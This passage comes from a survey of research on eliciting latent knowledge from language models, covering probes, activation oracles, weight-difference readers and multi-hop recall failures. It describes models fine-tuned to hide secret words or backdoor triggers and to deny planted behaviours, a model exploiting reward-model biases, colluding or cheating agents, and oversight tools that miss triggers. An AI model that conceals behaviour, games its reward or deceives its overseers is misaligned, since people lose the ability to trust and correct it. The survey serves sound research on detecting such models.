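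The labels also determine what a probe detects. A probe for tampering and a probe for the diamond give different results when the protector saves the diamond and also tampers with a measurement. This happened in half of the programs that Roger and colleagues generated. They left these programs out of the test because either kind of probe could help discourage tampering. The difference would matter to an owner deciding whether to approve a plan. Neither probe would detect a fire in the next room, even if the model had represented one.

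A probe might also learn to report what a person would say. The diamond benchmark can expose a probe that copies someone who sees only the measurements, since such a person would call every fake result real. The quirky models are a weaker test because people can work out the right answer to all of Bob's questions, so a probe for what a careful person would conclude would score the same as a probe for the truth. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which they leave to future work. Their models are truthful on the questions that people can check, whereas a dangerous model might use a process that never tracks the truth but gives false answers only where nobody can check.

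### Probes in unfamiliar situations

Later experiments give reasons for caution about how well probes generalize. Earlier researchers had separated honest from deceptive responses in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to find a similar signal in Llama 3.1 8B with a probe for agents told to collude. The probe scored only 0.60 to 0.66, and 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios it hadn't trained on.

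Another LessWrong post, *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, describes probes on a model that sometimes cheats. The probes scored about 0.85 within a single experimental condition but close to chance when the researcher held out a whole condition. In an intervention test, suppressing the signal the probes detected didn't reduce the cheating.

These are small experiments on different questions, and they don't overturn the results on quirky models. But in the main quirky experiments, Alice's and Bob's questions differed only in the name. A plan that could do serious harm may not resemble anything in the training set, so the held-out scenarios are closer to what an overseer would face. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, describe designing such tests as a continuing challenge, and they reached firm conclusions by working in an artificial grid world whose causes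 they knew exactly.

### Latent knowledge defined by activations

Many researchers now treat latent knowledge as whatever a probe can find. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, for example, assess it by checking whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when a statement is reversed. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, give a formal definition. A model that answers a question wrongly has latent knowledge of the right answer, y*, if some layer has a linear function φ for which

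φ(h(y*)) > φ(h(y)) for every wrong answer y,

where h(y) is the vector of activations at that layer when the model reads the question followed by answer y.

Taken literally, this definition could count a model as knowing nearly every answer it gets wrong, including facts that appeared nowhere in its training, because it allows a different linear function for each question. With four possible answers, the activations are four points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some linear function will rank any one of them first unless the points line up in a very unusual way. Park and colleagues also check that the direction they find affects the model's answer. But changing the activations can push a model towards an answer it had no knowledge of, so this check isn't enough by itself. The same function also has to pick out right answers on many questions that weren't used to choose it, which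 Mallen and colleagues tested.

Even with that repair, the definition covers only what the model represents on a given run. That may be the right scope for the owner deciding on one plan. But the definition leaves out most of what Othello-GPT learned, since the model represents one game's board on a given run, while its weights let it compute the boards of millions of other games.

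## A fact trained into a model and read back in two ways

Othello-GPT learned from millions of games, so nobody can list everything its weights contain. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because researchers can invent a fact, train it into a model, and then run the model on prompts that never mention the fact. If a reader recovers the fact, it came either from the model or from a guess.

This work has produced two kinds of reader. One takes the activations from a single run, and the other starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

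### Models with a planted fact

The most common test models play a version of the game Taboo. Each is a copy of a language model fine-tuned to help users guess one word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* introduces these models and two others. One learned to answer as if the user were of a particular gender, while denying that it knew the user's gender. The other learned to follow instructions written in base64, a simple code for text, without revealing them. Unlike the other secrets, these instructions change with each prompt.

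Invented biographies provide a test using ordinary facts that the model isn't hiding. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made up 100 people and generated 500 biographies and interviews about each, covering six attributes such as favourite food and board game. Maria Silva, for example, might like pizza and mancala. After fine-tuning on these texts, the models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly.

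Many of the experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for fine-tuning. The adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix W. The correction is a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = AB, and its rank is at most the number of columns in A. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction can be stored as 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The adapter is therefore a compact record of what fine-tuning changed, and researchers can switch it on and off.

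### How a stored word reaches the activations

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations h by W. After fine-tuning it computes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh.

The stored fact enters the activations only through the second term, which depends on the input as well as on the weights. A rank-1 correction makes this easy to see. It has the form ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so

ΔWh = (a · h) b.

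As with Michael Jordan and basketball, the number a · h measures how well the input matches a, and it scales the direction b. If a stood for a request for a hint and b for "moon", a hint request would add a lot of "moon" to the activations, while a question about tax would add almost none. Real adapters correct many layers at once, and their vectors rarely have such clear meanings.

Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a trace in a model's activations on almost any input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly from the web, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens (pieces of text). They then translated the average into words, or added a multiple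 of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes gave a baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning roughly the right topic. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no clues reached those scores for 39% and 1% of the models.

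The likely cause is overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. When the researchers removed the trace, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning texts and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing in as much web text as fine-tuning text hid the topic so well that no agent's average score exceeded 2, but it also made the false facts harder to train in, especially in one model. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

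A method that reads facts out of a model could do well on narrowly trained test models and then fail on the models that companies release. As a precaution, Karvonen and colleagues made ordinary chat 90% of the fine-tuning data for their Taboo and gender models.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in words. Unlike a probe, it accepts any written question.

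Karvonen and colleagues built oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 3.5, each starting from a copy of the model it would read. A prompt for an oracle might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the vector v to the oracle's own activations h at that place:

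h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so only its direction carries information. The Claude oracle differed in several details. For instance, it replaced its own activations instead of adding to them.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracles had to predict the words before or after the passage that the activations came from, which requires no human labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The last 64,000 were questions about instructions given to a chatbot, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The activations came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the original model. The oracles never saw activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so naming a secret word was a new task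 for them.

| What the oracle had to report | Where the fact was | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Weights | 21% | 4% (best earlier method using the model's internals) |
| Coded instruction | Prompt | 59% | 52% (the same) |
| Attribute of an invented person, open models | Weights | about 14% | about 5% (oracle without the training) |

The Claude oracle got 35% of the invented people's attributes right. On the gender test, the oracles also beat earlier methods that use the model's internals. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that needs no activations did better than the oracle. That method begins the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence.

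Karvonen and colleagues also tried to detect tendencies trained into models. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, using training data that was half ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, and an agent used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. These hypotheses scored about 2 out of 5, the same as those from the method of Minder and colleagues. Typically, the agent's hypothesis identified that the model had been trained on finance but not that the advice was bad.

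The biography results are less impressive when compared with the model's own answers, because asking a model about a fact it isn't hiding is far more effective than reading its activations. However, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Their knowledge was brittle, and the activations for a name alone may never have contained much of it.

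### What the choice of prompt brings out

Karvonen and colleagues ran the model on "My name is Maria Silva" to read out her favourite food. An auditor who had never heard of her would not think of that prompt. To read out the secret words, they used prompts that asked for the word, such as "What is the word?" The model doesn't reveal the word, but it has to process a question about it.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) compared several kinds of prompt on their own Taboo models. An ordinary oracle named the exact word 93% of the time when cooperative models were giving hints, but did worse on models that had learned to refuse. They also translated the average change in activations directly into words, which ranked the secret word high when cooperative models gave hints. For models that refuse, the results of this method on unrelated requests were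 sometimes close to chance. A probe could still identify which secret a model held from almost any prompt, though it may have been detecting the individual model rather than the word.

How often an oracle finds the secret word also depends on which layer's activations it reads. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) trained an oracle for Qwen3.6 27B that found the word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time from halfway. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer was a quarter of the way through. An oracle may therefore find nothing because it was given the wrong prompt or the wrong layer.

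### Asking a model what fine-tuning changed

The second kind of reader doesn't need a prompt that brings up the fact. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, set the task as follows: given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, produce an answer in words. Their method is called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It trains an extra adapter, A, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. The training minimises the average of

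−log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ with A added)

over many fine-tuned models Mᵢ, where qᵢ is a question and yᵢ the right answer. Only A changes during this training. Afterwards, anyone can add it to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask the question.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which gave a model a hidden topic. One made the model bring up basketball, but only when the message began with "Your SEP code is 432". They trained A on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100, always asking "What topic were you trained on?" In a second experiment, each model learned 100 news stories expanded from one headline, and A had to supply the headline, which the model had never seen. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

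| Adapter added | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The method found topics about as well as asking the model 20 questions with the secret code included. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which had never appeared in training. But an adapter trained on topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa.

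The method also failed to find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three-digit code, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that revealing a behaviour only requires setting it off, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards from the detector to the input that activates it. In the rank-1 picture, the topic would be in b and the trigger in a. An adapter that pushes the model towards b can bring out the topic without anyone knowing a.

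Calling this a weight reader is a little loose, because the extra adapter changes how the fine-tuned model runs and never receives the weights as a list of numbers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it mainly interprets weights or activations. It differs from an activation oracle in that the only prompt is a question about training, so the answer isn't about any particular case.

A less narrow successor, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used larger models and several hundred examples of planted behaviour, from harmful role-play to errors introduced only when correcting spelling. It added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. It then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours and to deny it. An auditing agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time,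 compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used the model's internals, a group that included activation oracles.

The reports tend to describe effects and leave out causes. One test model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, its reports disclosed 16 of them, up from 2, but never stated that the purpose was a high score. Other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine ciphers, the reports disclosed the compliance at least once but did not mention the cipher. Performance is also hard to predict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, and the rate at which the adapters reported the behaviour ranged from 0% to 100%.

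### Reading an adapter without running it

The numbers in an adapter are awkward to interpret because many sets of numbers have the same effect. For any invertible matrix R,

AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B),

so two adapters can look completely different and still make the same correction. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert every correction to a standard form first. From that form, their system predicts an adapter's attributes and how well it performs, without running the model, but it doesn't write out the content.

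Other methods break a correction into its main directions, called singular vectors, which are pairs like a and b above, ranked by how much each pair contributes. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, applied this to adapters that stored skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks such as reviewing code. They first removed what all the adapters had in common, then translated the remaining output directions into words. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. The words were unordered, so they showed the document's subject but not its instructions.

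Swadha and colleagues also trained several systems to write out the whole document, and repeated each test with an adapter for a different skill. The scores are the share of the original's key instructions that each system recovered:

| What the writer works from | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Words and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
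| The same text, with the adapter running in the model | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The first system looks as good as the second until it is tested with the wrong adapter. It then writes much the same things, which shows that its output depends little on what the weights contain. Running the adapter nearly doubled the best result from weights alone, probably because the frozen model already performs the calculation that a system that reads only the weights would have to learn to imitate.

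Even this worked only when training had stored the document. If the adapter had learned just the behaviour that the document produces, trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. A model can learn to repeat Maria Silva's biography because it is in the training texts, but a habit may never have been put into words anywhere. For such adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an agent run the model with and without the adapter on real tasks and write down the differences. On a text-based game of household chores, the agent's instructions recovered 58% to 71% of the adapter's benefit. But when the behaviour was easy to guess, an agent with no adapter to study did equally well by trial and error.

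### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle is a language model with a lot of general knowledge of its own. If it reads another model's activations for "United States" and reports that the currency is the dollar, the other model may have retrieved that fact, or the oracle may have identified the country from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two forerunners of activation oracles on questions of this kind. One was LatentQA, which trains the describing model on the same questions about chatbot instructions that activation oracles later used. As a control, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text without activations. LatentQA and the control both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact on Llama 3.1 8B. On Ministral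 8B, LatentQA scored 61% and the control 68%.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched or beat LatentQA on four of the six kinds of fact. The two controls show that we can't tell from these questions whether LatentQA ignores what the model whose activations it reads has worked out.

PersonaQA, which Li and colleagues devised, was meant to settle the matter. In the first version, people's attributes fit the associations of their names, so a describing model could guess them. The second version shuffles the attributes, and the third uses invented attributes as well as invented names. In each case the researchers trained the facts into the model under study and not into the describing model. Averaged over the six attributes, the results for Llama were:

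| Version | LatentQA, from activations | Ordinary model, from text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 33% | 15% |
| Attributes shuffled | 4% | 1% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% |

When LatentQA read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. It described Maria Silva based on what her name suggests, rather than on the facts in the weights of the model it was reading.

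Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by training the describing model on the invented biographies and giving it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. A faithful description would have contained none of the invented facts, but LatentQA averaged 27% accuracy. Some of this could be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and random guessing would score at least 10%. Even so, the result is worrying because an auditor could conclude that a harmless model held facts that came only from the describing model.

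Karvonen and colleagues reply with their results on shuffled biographies. Their oracles had never learned the biographies, and the prompts contained only names, so the improvement from 5% to 14% must have come from the activations. Torrielli and colleagues have a similar safeguard, since without activations an oracle's input is the same for all 20 secret words and it could be right at most one time in 20. Their four oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method of asking. These results establish that oracles can get some of the planted knowledge from the activations. They are compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because the same oracle can pass on a little of what the other model knows and fill the gaps with its own guesses.

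Goel and colleagues argue that their method avoids the problem because any information about a change in the weights must, by construction, come from inside the model. That rules out copying from the prompt, but not guessing. The writer that scored 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one was also supposed to be reading weights. But guessing can't explain a score of 4.76 on 100 different hidden topics, and testing with the wrong adapter is an easy way to check less clear cases.

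There is also evidence that sharing weights with the model under study helps. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a separate role within the same model that uses the assistant's weights to read the conversation and answer questions about what the assistant did, such as whether it ran the code it claimed to have run. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 at detecting misbehaviour, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger external models trained on the same questions and answers scored 0.684 and 0.647.

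### Confident answers and blind spots

An overseer also needs to know when an oracle's answers are reliable. Torrielli and colleagues prompted oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle gave a rating of 100 on essentially every question, and another gave higher ratings, on average, when its answers were wrong. For a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave both a correct and an incorrect answer a rating of 100. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, the correct answer came up in 75% of the replies and the incorrect one in 10%. For every oracle, agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide to correctness than stated confidence.

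Scoring a list of candidates worked best. Given the 20 possible words, the oracles picked the right one 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% when they answered freely. Most of the wrong free answers weren't on the list, and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. The possible answers to a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" are known in advance, which favours narrow elicitation, but nobody tested a question like that in these experiments.

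Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles were worst at naming a secret when they had been trained on activations from a model with the same secret. They had expected training on a particular secret-keeping model to make an oracle an expert on that model. With cooperative models trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with other secrets 71%, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret 35%. The failure was specific to the word. When a model held both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the other oracle did the reverse.

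The oracles still had the information, because a probe could find the secret in their own activations. Undoing the oracle's training in a block of middle layers partly restored the answer, so the oracles were failing to put the information into words. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all the activations during training but never mentioned in the correct answers.

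If that is correct, the problem may extend beyond planted secrets. Everything a model knew before fine-tuning is also in the background, and nobody can train an oracle on a copy of the model that lacks this knowledge. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with their introspection adapter. When they planted two behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the same behaviours were already in the model on which they trained the adapter, the rates fell to 10% or less. Both experiments are small, but they suggest that readers are better at finding what was added to a model after their training than what was already there.

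### What is true tonight and what training put in

Fine-tuning taught the model to decode an instruction and obey it, and a good weight reader might report that habit. But the instruction itself arrives with the prompt, so recovering it takes a reader of the activations from that run. In this test anyone could also decode the prompt by hand, but an overseer could not count on doing so if the model had made up the code.

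The hidden topics show the opposite. Running the basketball model on ordinary messages might reveal nothing unusual in its answers, and little in its activations if the fine-tuning was broad. The extra adapter can still get the model to reveal the topic without any message containing the code. Suppose someone had fine-tuned the SmartVault's AI system to let a thief in whenever a certain van was parked outside. A weight reader might reveal that the system sometimes helps thieves, which would be reason enough not to install the system. Judging by the results on triggers, the weight reader would probably not identify the van, and it could not show whether the diamond was safe on a particular night.

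Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering both kinds of question in *Split Personality Training*. They took the model that had learned to exploit biases in its scoring and trained an adapter that switches on after the model has replied, to review the reply. The model had never reported an exploit when asked to review itself. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the replies that contained one and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. The original Llama 3.3 70B, which was given only the text, flagged 46.1%. That comparison overstates the benefit of access to the model's internals, because the original model had no training in writing such reviews.

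The written reviews are better evidence. In one, the model explained that it had included a detail because "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Researchers had invented that bias, and in one version of the experiment the adapter's training data came entirely from a model that had never learned the bias. The model therefore drew on something fine-tuning had put into its weights and applied it to the reply it was reviewing.

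## Two stored facts that the model must combine

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to apply it to the case it is processing. Suppose it learned from one textbook that compound A breaks down into B, and from another that B attacks the material of a certain seal. An engineer asks it to forecast the results of a plan to store A next to such a seal. To warn her that B could damage the seal, the model must recall both facts while processing the plan and then combine them, and it can fail at either step.

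### How a model recalls one fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, such as when they complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, the activations at the end of the subject's name gain much of what the model associates with the subject. For example, the researchers could read "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" from the activations for "Iron Man". Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last word of the prompt. Later layers use attention, which carries information from one word to another, to extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's activations. The researchers saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. When they blocked attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers,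 the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

On this account, if the engineer asked what compound A breaks down into, early layers would add B to the activations for A, along with A's uses and smell, and later layers would pick out B. But her plan doesn't include that question. B might be weakly represented among everything else the model associates with A, and nothing would cause later layers to pick it out.

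*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later described several mechanisms that each contribute to the right answer, none of them sufficient alone. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the earlier account for GPT-style models, but found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the blocks of weights that Geva and colleagues had emphasised.

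The order of the steps can also change when a question chains several facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied chains of four facts in Llama 3 8B. On average, they could read the final answer from the activations at about layer 4, but the first intermediate answer only between layers 5 and 6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. Someone looking for the seal's failure in the activations therefore can't count on finding A, B and the damage in that order.

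### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

Recall can fail even when a question needs only one fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by scoring how well a model ranks possible answers. The score for a question is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranks higher. The paper compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe that reads the model's activations for the question and a proposed answer.

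One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers were two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to write "BMW" than anything else. Ranking the answers by their probability put the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

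Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method using only output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This helps an overseer who can read activations, but someone has to propose the right answer first, as with the secret words. Gekhman and colleagues also left related facts out of their measure, so a perfect score on what B does to the seal wouldn't show that the model connects B with compound A.

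By 2026, several groups were treating wrong answers to factual questions as failures to access stored knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed.

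A much smaller hint can also work. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors.

### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't combine

A model may answer questions about A and B correctly and still not connect them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires combining the two facts.

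The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, with the two facts in each pair always in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question that required both facts, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The other 243 pairs were used for testing. The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

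A forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. If a model computes in layer 20 that A produces B, it can't then use a fact about B stored in layer 10. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the facts into the layers in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. Training the model to represent the intermediate person in its activations didn't help either.

Models did combine two facts with above-chance accuracy when both had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in its original training. In one test of the last condition, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model correctly recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but answered about 20% of the combined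 questions correctly. It would have answered about 64% if it had combined every pair of facts it could recall.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation from a small model trained from scratch. The model could combine two facts only if it had already used the second fact as the last step of another combination. In the seal example, it would need to have practised on another compound that breaks down into B. Without such practice, the lower layers still worked out B from A, but the upper layers couldn't then look up what B does to the seal. When the model learned that fact, its lower layers did the lookup from the word "B", and its upper layers learned only to pass the answer to the output.

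The researchers fixed this by running the activations through the same layers a second time. Written reasoning may help an ordinary model for a similar reason. Once the model has written "B", the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, where the lookup can begin.

Practice combining some facts may not help a model combine others. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One model had 97% accuracy on single facts but scored about 1% on questions that combined two. Adding training texts that combined facts raised the score to as much as 76% for the people in those texts. The score never exceeded 2% for people who appeared only in ordinary biographies.

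Larger models are better at combining two stored facts. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested whether models could answer questions without written reasoning, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The questions were designed so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
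|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt continued after the question with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers carry no relevant information, but they give a model more computation before it has to answer. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance with four facts. Newer models did not always score higher, since Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5.

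Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the text they are given. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters read three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When finding a person's birth year required combining two of these sentences, no model reliably did better than guessing among the three years.

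The engineer can look for the source of a failure by asking about each fact separately. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B this way. For 1,029 of the two-fact questions, the model answered both single questions correctly, but it got the combined question wrong in 420 of these cases (41%). The test isn't conclusive, because a model may recall a fact when asked about it directly but not when the fact is one step in a longer question. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failed combinations to this weaker recall.

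### An honest reporter with no warning to give

Suppose the engineer has a perfectly honest reporter that reads the activations from the model's run on her plan. The reporter's answer depends on how far the model got in combining the two facts.

| What the model does with the plan | Honest answer to "Will the seal hold?" |
|---|---|
| Doesn't recall that A breaks down into B | Yes |
| Recalls that A breaks down into B, but doesn't connect B with the seal | Yes |
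| Works out that B will attack the seal, but writes that the plan is safe | No |

The reporter helps only in the last case. In the SmartVault, the forecast was right, so the tampering had to leave a trace in the latent state. Here, if the model never combined the two facts, it forecasts an intact seal because its latent state represents the seal as holding. The forecast is wrong, and the direct translator repeats the mistake. A program that checks whether the forecast has the normal explanation might also approve the plan, since the model reaches this forecast the same way it does for any other seal.

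One response is that the model doesn't know the seal will fail, so ELK has nothing to elicit. This fits the informal signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues describe, since they look for a feature that is active on the particular input. The verdict is less clear under the definition of Friedl and colleagues, for whom an honest answer is the agent's best guess. Probability theory treats an agent as if it had already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. By that standard, the honest answer is that the seal will fail, though nothing in the activations represents this.

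A system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the best forecast will tend to favour plans whose dangers the predictor has missed. The engineer could then face such mistakes more often than if plans were chosen at random, so calling the problem ignorance makes it sound too much like bad luck. The model could have warned her if she had asked it two simple questions.

The other response is to make the model combine its facts before anyone reads its activations. The engineer could ask the model what each substance in the plan breaks down into and what each product does to nearby parts. She could then run the model on the plan again, with its answers in the context, and ask the reporter her question about the seal.

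She can do this without suspecting A or B. A plan with 20 substances and 30 parts has 600 pairs, which a program could check. Checking every pair among 1,000 facts that might matter would take 499,500 questions, so the method depends on knowing roughly what kind of danger to look for. It would probably miss a danger that arises in a way nobody thought to ask about, like the transistor exploit in the SmartVault.

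Prompting the model to write out its reasoning gives it a chance to connect the two facts. The written conclusion may be false, so reading the activations is still useful because the reporter can check what the model concluded.

### Does the prompt create the knowledge?

If the engineer's prompt mentions that B attacks the seal, a warning from the model is weak evidence that it had stored that fact. Even a neutral question can suggest that something is wrong. The experiments on recall offer several ways to separate what a model had stored from what it got from the prompt.

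Calderon and colleagues also looked at facts that the models apparently hadn't stored. Written reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of these, a much smaller share than for the stored facts. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored, though some of the answers may come from inference or lucky guesses.

Sok and colleagues had the same concern, because the first token of an answer gives away part of it. They compared right beginnings with wrong ones that were the same type of answer and that the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently, so they must have had some information of their own about the answer. As a similar control, the engineer could ask the same questions about a compound known to be harmless to the seal. If the model gives the same warning, it probably comes from the way she asked.

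The numbers from 1 to 300 are an even cleaner test because they contain no information about chemistry. If they lead the model to conclude that the seal will fail, both facts must have come from its weights. The experiment with these numbers scored the models' answers and didn't read their activations, but researchers could run a reporter on the same prompts.

A further risk of written reasoning is that a model may invent the facts it writes down. A later paper, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), found that models often reach an answer by first recalling related facts, and that the answer was substantially more likely to be wrong when any of those facts were false. If the model wrongly wrote that A breaks down into some harmless compound, the engineer might be falsely reassured, and a reporter reading the next run would honestly report a conclusion based on the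 error. The engineer can at least look up each written step in a handbook, because "A breaks down into B" is general knowledge that people can check without understanding the whole plan.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the contribution of such steps easier to measure. They train one model to write down missing facts, then give these to a second model whose weights stay fixed. The second model answers the question with and without the added facts, so any improvement must come from them. A language model classified over 80% of the added facts as connecting information that didn't follow from the documents provided. This suggests that those facts came from the first model's weights, but its training rewarded facts that led to right answers, so it may have learned some useful guesses.

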